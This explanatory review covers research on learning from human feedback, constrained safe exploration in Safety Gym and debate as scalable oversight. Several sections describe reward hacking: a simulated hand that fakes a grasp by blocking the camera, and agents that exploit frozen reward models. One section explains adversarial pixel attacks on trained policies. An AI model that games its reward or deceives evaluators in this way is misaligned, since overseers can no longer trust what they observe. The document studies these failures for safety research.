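*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent live and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. A simple model learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval. The agent does not add up future approval, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games.

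In the 2017 method, labelers judge only what happens in a clip, and the reinforcement learning algorithm learns which actions lead to good moments later. They also don't have to watch the agent live, which would be impractical for an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice.

Comparisons came from another line of work. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with swarms of robots in mind, where an expert can neither write a reward for each robot nor demonstrate what it should do, but can still rank what the robots did. Their agent shows the expert a complete attempt, and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The algorithm then updates its estimate of what the expert wants and chooses the next attempt accordingly. On two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, it learned a competent policy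 from a couple of dozen rankings. In *Interactive Robot Education*, the same researchers dealt with experts who make mistakes or lose interest, the problem that the 10 per cent allowance addresses.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), replaced complete attempts with short clips and chose questions by disagreement. They assumed the expert has a target policy and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do. Both clips had to begin from the same state, so the method needed a simulator that could start from any state. Christiano and colleagues dropped this requirement, so their labelers had to compare clips from quite different situations.

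In these experiments, a program rather than a person supplied the preferences for both APRIL and Wilson's method, based on a rule in one case and a target policy in the other. Both methods used simple models that took weighted sums of features. In APRIL, a clustering program derived the features from the agent's own sensor and motor readings, although Christiano and colleagues described the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded.

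The main advance in 2017 was making comparisons work with deep networks and real people, on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games played from screen pixels. The researchers estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the studies by Akrour and colleagues, but used less than ten times as much human time because the clips were so short.

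## How well did learning from comparisons work in games and simulated robots?

Christiano and colleagues mostly tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this function from the agent, trained the agent from comparisons alone, and then used the function to score its performance.

The researchers compared three kinds of training. In the first, people chose between pairs of clips. In the second, a program always chose the clip that earned more of the true reward, which was hidden from the agent. The researchers called the program's answers synthetic. The third was ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They hoped that learning from comparisons would do nearly as well as this with far less information.

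The researchers also had to remove clues about the task from the environments. A robot simulation usually ends an episode when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the task even if it gets no reward. They let the episodes continue and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward instead. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot, Ant, run. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had learned to reward behavior that usually comes before success, which would make it better shaped than the true reward.

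Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. The exception was Ant, where human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to help it learn. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

There is less evidence for human feedback than for synthetic feedback. Each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages over five, and the researchers found that training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one. Because time was short, one of the researchers did the judging for two of the eight tasks.

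The tasks were also simple. Each reward was a short formula in positions and velocities, and the instructions to contractors roughly put it into words. For Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the stated goal was to move to the right as fast as possible. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already written down, which is easier than the problem that motivated the method.

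### Seven Atari games

The Atari agents got 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results were mixed. With synthetic comparisons, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, even with only 3,300 comparisons. They approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it.

Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of synthetic ones 40 per cent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggested this may have been because people made mistakes, contractors on the same run judged differently, or contractors worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate many answers on one short stretch of the agent's learning.

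Two games stood out:

- In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. With human feedback the agent never got past the first level, possibly because a clip of less than two seconds is hard to follow.
- In Enduro, an agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so A3C, the original version of the A2C algorithm used here, has little reward to learn from. The labelers tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained beat A3C.

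Leike and colleagues called the Enduro result superhuman, but wrote that in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout, the system "failed to work at all". Amodei said the results were limited for the moment to very simple environments, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

### Goals that had no reward function

The researchers then taught three behaviours for which they had no reward:

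- Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.
- Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for much of an episode, but changes in the background confused it.

OpenAI said the backflip took about 900 bits of human feedback, since each choice between two clips conveys at most one bit. Hopper, the robot learning the backflip, practised for about 70 hours of simulated time.

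These demonstrations come closest to the method's real purpose, but are also the hardest to assess. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and, unlike the contractors, understood the system. Without a reward function, they had no score to report, so they published videos instead.

The method was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing, for one day on a rented machine with a single graphics chip. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of human labor, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that there was little to gain from further reducing the number of comparisons, because the computing already cost nearly as much as the labor.

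### Tools and a reproduction

In August 2017, OpenAI released RL-Teacher, code that let others try the method. It consisted of a reward model, some example agents and a web page where a person could compare clips. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, the system was less than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. The *rl-teacher* documentation credits Max Harms with writing substantial parts of the code and training a simulated walking robot to do ballet. According to the same documentation, the published videos of such tricks are all cherry-picked. Harms later extended the code to Atari games.

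Matthew Rahtz, a programmer, wrote his own version as a side project. He expected it to take three months, but it took eight and cost about $850 in computing, according to his *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. An error in how his code rescaled rewards and pixels held him up for a couple of months. It was hard to find because the reward model still predicted the comparisons well. His published code eventually trained one agent to play Pong from synthetic comparisons and another to keep level with cars in Enduro from human comparisons.

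Rahtz also found that settings he had trusted on his simplest task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, succeeded in only one run out of three. This is a reason to be careful with the 2017 results with human feedback, because a good or bad result from a single run of a game may depend a lot on luck.

### What happened when the feedback stopped

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and training the agents again with synthetic comparisons. In the most revealing test, they collected all the comparisons at the start, from an untrained agent, instead of throughout training. This offline data collection worked badly. The number of comparisons can't explain the failure on Atari, where the offline agents got 5,000 and the others got 5,500.

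In Pong, the offline agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so its clips probably included many lost points and very few won ones. The reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but had little chance to learn that getting it past the opponent is good.

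Leike and colleagues explained the danger more generally. Once the feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate the reward for new situations. Some of its estimates will be too high, and reinforcement learning steers the agent towards those situations. If people are still comparing clips, they can rate the strange behaviour lower soon after it appears.

Another test replaced clips with single steps on the robot tasks. The reward model would have needed many more comparisons to do as well as it did with clips. Each clip covered 15 to 60 steps, so each comparison gave information about all of them.

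### The hand in front of the camera

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if people can't see what is wrong. OpenAI's June 2017 announcement described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The endless volleys in Pong had a different cause. The reward model had failed to learn what the judge wanted, and more comparisons would have corrected it. The robot hand satisfied the judge, who saw only one camera angle, couldn't tell how far away the hand was, and preferred the clips that looked like a successful grasp. A reward model that predicted this judge's choices perfectly would still have rewarded the trick, and more comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced it.

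OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, without changing the learning algorithm. But the researchers could only do this because they knew the grasp was fake. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a later discussion of RLHF, uses the hand to illustrate the general risk that RLHF can reward a system for bad behavior that looks better to its evaluators than it is.

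### Adding demonstrations

An agent that learns only from comparisons has to stumble on good behaviour before anyone can prefer it, and in some games this almost never happens. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore gave their agents examples from an expert game tester, who played three to nine episodes of each game, or about 12 to 84 minutes at normal speed.

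The agent first copied the expert and then learned from comparisons, as in 2017. In some experiments the researchers also created comparisons automatically, pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better. They trained the agent with a version of DQN, which estimates the return from each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

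They tested nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons each. Six came from the 2017 set. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are difficult because a player has to explore for a long time before scoring.

Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons usually beat pure imitation. Ibarz and colleagues reported this for seven of the nine games in their abstract, but their results section names only Private Eye as an exception, which implies eight. Demonstrations helped greatly in the three exploration games and in Qbert. Without them, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons alone. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

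The researchers also compared their agents with agents that had the same demonstrations and the true game score. The table shows average scores, with synthetic comparisons for the learned reward:

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
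| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents with a learned reward beat the expert's average score in three games, though Ibarz and colleagues claimed superhuman play only for Pong and Enduro. In most of the other games, the agents scored far below the expert. In Enduro, the expert played worse than every trained agent, and the demonstrations lowered the agent's performance.

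In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots at enemies, collects divers and must surface for air. The agents never learned to surface, partly because the penalty for the end of a game was smaller than what they gained by staying down and shooting. Comparisons also made it hard to learn that bringing up a full load of divers is worth much more than shooting an enemy, because they record only which clip is better, not how much better.

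The human judges in this study often did worse than the program. They were better only on Beamrider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Labelers made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons, but this seriously hurt the results only on Montezuma's Revenge. In trying to be helpful, they also marked the agent down for dying in that game, which the real score does not punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Rewarding partial progress in this way had helped the Enduro agent in 2017.

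### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

A reward model that has captured the goal should be able to train a new agent. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained an agent from scratch against it. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than a changing one. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they exploited flaws in the reward model, so that the reward it gave them rose dramatically while their real score collapsed.

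One cause of reward hacking was that the learned reward followed the true one well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and an agent could exploit rewards that arrived at slightly the wrong moment. When people kept judging during training, they could mark down an exploit once it became common. The researchers saw scores drop temporarily even with this online feedback, especially when the answers contained errors, but they saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They concluded that continued human feedback during training was effective against reward hacking in Atari.

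McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, examined this test more closely than the 2018 paper had. They trained agents on HalfCheetah, the 2017 Cheetah task, with synthetic comparisons, then froze each reward model and trained five new agents on it. They varied the original agent's training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents perform worse.

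Their explanation is that an agent that improves quickly produces mostly good clips. The reward model then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but gets few examples of the bad running that comes before. A new agent starts with no skill and needs guidance through that early stage, where the model's rewards may be close to arbitrary because it has so little data.

McKinney and colleagues found a remedy in a much simpler world of two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward model, some new agents earned almost no true reward, because the model overestimated the reward in places the first agent rarely visited. Averaging five models reduced those errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first. Christiano and colleagues had averaged three models in 2017, but Ibarz and colleagues had used only one. Nobody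 has shown that this difference explains the failures in Atari, and McKinney and colleagues warned that their remedies might not work on larger problems.

They also questioned what the 2017 method learns. If a reward model can train only the agent it was trained alongside, they argued, the method learns a policy, and the reward is an aid to training. This matters to anyone who wants to use the same reward to train a more powerful agent later, though it may not matter to someone who keeps the agent and discards the reward model.

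## Can an agent learn by trial and error without accidents?

An agent in a game or a simulation can crash as often as it needs to. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot that learns by trial and error to assemble widgets. At first it might flail at random and hit someone. The factory can fence the robot off, or shut it down whenever a person comes near, but those measures won't work for every system that must learn around people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this the safe exploration problem. Human feedback on the robot's goal would not necessarily solve it, because the harm comes from the learning itself.

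In November 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed a way to define the problem and measure progress on it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the successes of reinforcement learning had come from simulators. They expected that developers would have to train agents in the real world, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate.

### A limit instead of a penalty

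Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to settle on one framework, constrained reinforcement learning. At each step the agent gets a reward as usual, and also a separate number, the cost. In their experiments the cost was 1 if the agent had just done something unsafe and 0 if it hadn't. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

maximise Jᵣ(π) subject to J꜀(π) ≤ d

Jᵣ(π) is the policy's expected total reward in an episode, J꜀(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the cost limit that the designer chooses. The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy may exceed it in some episodes if it stays far enough below it in others.

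A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every accident. OpenAI illustrated the drawback with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a careful car makes 10 trips a day at 10 points each and never collides, while a reckless one makes 14 trips and has three collisions. The reckless car earns more as long as the fine is below 13.3 points. If the fare doubles, the necessary fine doubles too. The designer can't work out the right fine without knowing how many extra trips a reckless car can make, which only training will show. With a constraint, the designer decides how many collisions are acceptable, and the fare doesn't matter.

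Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) had already shown in *Constrained Policy Optimization* how much the results of a fixed penalty depend on its weight. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but penalized it for leaving a safe area smaller than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred huge penalties. With a weight of 5, it avoided them but never learned to earn any reward.

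### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method, which takes its name from the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, keeps the penalty but lets the training program change its size. The policy trains to maximise

L = Jᵣ(π) − λ × (J꜀(π) − d)

where λ is the weight on the cost. After each round, the program measures the average cost and updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (J꜀(π) − d))

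The number α sets the size of the adjustment. The value of λ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it, but never below zero.

In the car example, let the limit be one collision a day, with λ starting at 5 and α equal to 4. For simplicity, the example assumes that the car always adopts whichever driving style currently scores higher, whereas a real update would shift the policy only a little. The table omits λ × d because it is the same for both styles.

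| Day | λ | Careful score | Reckless score | The car's choice | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 140 − 15 = 125 | Reckless | 5 + 4 × (3 − 1) = 13 |
| 2 | 13 | 100 | 140 − 39 = 101 | Reckless | 13 + 4 × (3 − 1) = 21 |
| 3 | 21 | 100 | 140 − 63 = 77 | Careful | 21 + 4 × (0 − 1) = 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 100 | 140 − 51 = 89 | Careful | 17 + 4 × (0 − 1) = 13 |

Three collisions are two over the limit, so the first update adds 8 to λ. Reckless driving still scores one point more than careful driving, so the car becomes careful only after the second update. λ then falls, and on day 5 it is back at 13 and the car drives recklessly again. From day 2 onwards this pattern repeats every three days, with three collisions each time, which averages exactly one a day. The method meets the limit on average without anyone having to guess the fine, but the car keeps switching between reckless and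 careful driving.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues had noticed this kind of swing in 2017. In one experiment, a Lagrangian method kept a robot within its limit until the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than λ could adjust. They wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, not just the last one.

Their alternative was constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Like TRPO, it looks for the best new policy within a fixed KL distance δ of the old one, but it considers only policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. It recalculates λ from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the old value. If no nearby policy is predicted to meet the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

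They also proved how far a new policy can overshoot. If costs are discounted by γ, as returns usually are, then

J꜀(new π) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old one. The guarantee is loose, since with δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99 it allows an overshoot of about 1,400 times ε. The practical algorithm also relies on approximations, so the case for CPO depended on experiments. In the 2017 experiments, on the circle-running task and a second task where robots collected apples and avoided bombs, CPO held the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often over-corrected or under-corrected.

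### Safety Gym

Researchers in this field mostly invented their own tests, which made their methods hard to compare. So Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments where a robot has to do a job on a cluttered floor.

- Robots: Point turns and moves forwards or backwards, Car has two wheels with separate motors, and Doggo walks on four legs.
- Tasks: in Goal the robot goes to a series of marked spots, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a series of spots.
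- Things to avoid: danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, the wrong buttons, and "gremlins", which are objects that move around.

Each pairing of robot and task comes in three levels, with no hazards, some hazards or many. That makes 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The 9 without constraints are for checking whether an agent can do the task at all. The program changes the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent can't memorise a safe route.

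The researchers compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO ignored the costs, while CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO were designed to stay within a limit of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The researchers measured the final policy's reward and cost, and also the average cost per step over all of training, because an agent that ends up safe may have had many accidents first.

The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to plain PPO. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy exceeded the limit.

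| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but it removed only about 40 per cent of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that broke the limit below every agent that kept to it, so they ranked the Lagrangian methods higher. OpenAI called this surprising and said it overturned a previous result of Achiam's. The researchers blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new environments were harder than the old ones. They also left out a learned predictor of danger that Achiam and colleagues had used in 2017. That probably isn't the main reason CPO broke the limits, because it had nearly kept to them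 without the predictor in 2017.

The Lagrangian methods were safer but earned much less reward. In the environments with the most hazards, they earned about 15 per cent of PPO's reward or less. Under PPO-Lagrangian, the Doggo robot earned no reward and hit few vases because it went nowhere, even though plain PPO had taught the same robot to walk and score well.

None of these agents learned without accidents. A training run for Point or Car lasted 10 million steps, so a run that exactly met the limit throughout would still have included 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard methods that don't store past experience have to keep running into hazards to learn about them. They hoped that agents that store their experience or learn a model of their surroundings would do better.

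### Does a constraint solve the problem of writing a reward?

Some safety researchers doubted that constraints addressed the main difficulty, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and it can be as wrong as a reward function. Ray and colleagues replied that a cost function can be learned from people's judgements, just as a reward function can, and that splitting instructions into "do"s and "don't"s might make learning easier. A reward for assembling one kind of widget may be useless for another, but a cost for hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

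They offered this as a conjecture, and Safety Gym did not test it, because its cost functions were all written by hand. The conjecture is plausible for harms that a designer can name in advance. In CoastRunners, a limit on collisions might have stopped the boat from ramming its rivals, but it would not have made the boat finish the race.

### Attacks on trained agents

An agent can also fail after training if someone tampers with what it sees. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed how easily this can happen. The five researchers, three of them affiliated with OpenAI, trained agents on four Atari games with three algorithms, then altered the images that the trained agents received.

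Their attack worked out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would do more to steer the network away from its preferred action. It then shifted every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

altered picture = picture + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the picture and J is a loss that rises as the network's preference for its top action weakens. Shifting one pixel value has little effect, but the network took in about 28,000 of them at a time, and all the shifts raised J.

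On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. This change is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record, so an attacker would have to change the numbers inside the system rather than the picture on the screen. Other versions of the attack altered only a few pixels, but by a lot. In Pong, one drew a fake ball below the real one.

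Alterations calculated from a different network trained on the same game usually still worked, though less well, so an attacker did not need the agent's own network. Agents trained with DQN were more vulnerable than those trained with TRPO or A3C, but none was immune. Huang and colleagues suggested that someone might one day confuse a self-driving car with carefully placed paint on the road.

### What became of Safety Gym

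Safety Gym depended on software whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on current software at Peking University as *Safety-Gymnasium*. They kept Point, Car and Doggo, added new robots, tasks and cameras, and published code for 16 algorithms.

Their version is now the usual test bed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) used it to test filters that block unsafe actions before the agent takes them, and found that these can greatly reduce or even eliminate accidents during training without losing reward. This comes closer to what OpenAI wanted than any of the 2019 methods, but a filter has to be able to tell which actions are dangerous. *SB-TRPO* (2025) set the limit to zero instead of 25, and still used Lagrangian methods and CPO as baselines. A February 2026 paper, *How Does the Lagrangian Guide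 Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, still tested its method on tasks in which the Point and Car robots press buttons.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the idea onto graphics chips, where it runs up to 200 times faster. They tried seven safety methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with the limit still at 25. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96 per cent of the 24 cases, more than any other method, but got the best safe score in only two. Another of the seven, a version of PPO-Lagrangian that Achiam and two colleagues published in 2020, adjusts λ more quickly. It earned slightly more reward but broke the limit more often. When the agents had to learn from camera images, no method, including plain PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

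Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much luck affects such comparisons. With three training runs per task, the number Ray and colleagues used in 2019, the margin of error was about 40 per cent of the average score. Ray and colleagues averaged their results over 18 environments, which should have cancelled much of the noise. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is too wide to be luck, but the small difference between the two Lagrangian methods may be due to chance.

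### Why products used human feedback instead

Ray and colleagues were preparing for agents that would learn in the real world, but the product that became widely used was a chatbot. A bad answer during a chatbot's training goes to a labeler or a reward model and does no damage, so its developers had little need for safe exploration, but they lacked a way to specify which answers were good.

One of the harms that Ray and colleagues listed was a question-answering system that misleads people about medical emergencies. Hand-written cost functions could not cover this harm. A simulator can detect that a robot has touched a vase, but a programmer can't write a rule that reliably detects a misleading answer. Developers turned to reward models for that, and Ray later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

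Researchers have since combined the two lines of work, as Ray and colleagues had recommended. Ji and colleagues cite studies that used constrained reinforcement learning to make language models less toxic. The assumption that a language model can do no harm during training has also weakened, because developers now train models to act on real computers, where agents can do damage, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

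## Can a person judge a debate between agents who know more?

The judge preferred the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object because the judge saw it from a single camera angle. Someone who could see the whole scene might have warned the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed rewarding a second agent, as capable as the first, for exposing the first agent's mistakes to the judge.

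Debate was meant for tasks that people can't judge unaided, a problem known as scalable oversight. A person reading a long plan, for example, may miss a subtle flaw. An AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may not be able to tell whether the criticism is sound, and a reply to it may be just as hard to assess. Debate lets two agents continue this exchange until they reach a point simple enough for the person to judge.

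### The game

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

The developers might tell the judge to pick the agent that said the most useful true thing. Both agents can be copies of one network that trains by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess. After training, the developers can stop at step 2 and just ask for an answer. People would not have time to judge every debate during training, so Irving and colleagues planned to train a reward model on human verdicts, as in the 2017 work, and have it judge most of the debates.

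Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar loses to an honest opponent of equal skill, and training should push both agents towards honesty. Irving and colleagues wrote that only experiments could show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question and judge.

The main example in "AI Safety via Debate" is a person asking where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer that would change the person's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

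This debate leaves out Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers and every other destination. A full comparison would be a tree in which each suggestion branches into objections and each objection into replies, and it would be far too large for anyone to read. But Alice wants to win, so she raises the objection she thinks is strongest. If it fails, her weaker ones would probably have failed too. A single path chosen by two strong opponents is therefore evidence about the rest of the tree.

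The rules have to preserve this shortcut. If Alice had responded to "Bali" with "Hawaii", she should lose, because she would have admitted that Bali was better than Alaska. An agent also wins by refuting any one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered. Irving and colleagues compared the judge to a beginner at Go, who can't evaluate a move by AlphaZero but can watch two copies of it play to the end and count the score.

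### The comparison with complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that can do only fairly quick calculations, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They gave the agents unlimited computing power and asked which problems H could supervise. In the table, q is the question, and x, y and so on are the agents' statements.

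| Set-up | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers directly | H(q) accepts | P |
| One agent answers and the judge checks | there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Alice speaks and Bob replies | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob alternate for many turns | there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ … and H accepts | PSPACE |

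P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly. NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly, such as a large sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues matched P to learning from labelled answers and NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a person only has to recognise a good result.

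To see why debate reaches PSPACE, suppose a program uses 100 bits of memory. The memory can hold only 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns, so the program either finishes within that many steps or repeats itself forever. Alice claims that it finishes by answering yes, and she states what its memory holds halfway through. If her claim is false, her account of at least one half of the run is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then states what the memory holds in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved the general result more briefly, by citing a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can take the alternating form of a debate.

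They applied the same halving to counting primes. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64. Suppose Alice claims there are 19:

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
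| 51–52 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

Alice's two numbers must add up to the total she has just defended, so she can move the extra prime from one number to the other but can't remove it. After six rounds she has to claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and Bob wins. The judge has only had to do a few additions and test one number. A debate over how many primes there are among the first 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, would take 100 rounds.

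Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". The arguments show that a weak judge need not limit what the agents can learn if the agents play perfectly and the judge never makes a mistake. They don't show that training would lead agents to play perfectly or that people judge reliably. Bob also has to know the true count for every range, or he can't tell which half to dispute.

Simulations with random steps cause another problem. Alice can choose each random result so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues had no general protocol for this.

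### Debating with pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so the only formal experiment used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Two players argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge was a neural network that saw only a few of its pixels. In the six-pixel version, one player named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until each had revealed three. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the player defending the false digit could choose misleading ones.

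The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and kept it fixed during the debates. A search program with no training played for both players, choosing each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations of the game against the judge. The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the share of debates that the honest player won, averaged over who went first.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits in advance |
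|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain from debate depended on making the liar commit to a false digit at the start. With six pixels, debate added 29.5 points to the judge's accuracy under that rule, but only 15 if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the gain shrank from 37 points to 11.5. A committed liar left the honest player with only one false digit to rule out, instead of nine. The liar still got to try every false digit, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of them.

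The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The result supports the claim that lying is harder than telling the truth in a game where the judge can trust every piece of evidence. But the researchers decided in advance which agent would be honest, so the experiment doesn't show that training agents by debate would make them honest.

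They also built a website where three people could play a similar game. Two of them see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge sees only their words and any rectangles they draw, and each debater may reveal one pixel. In the paper's example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another lie. As they continue, the dispute narrows towards a single pixel that Alice can reveal.

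Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in this debate game if the players knew how to play, but they played it only informally.

### What the paper's authors worried about

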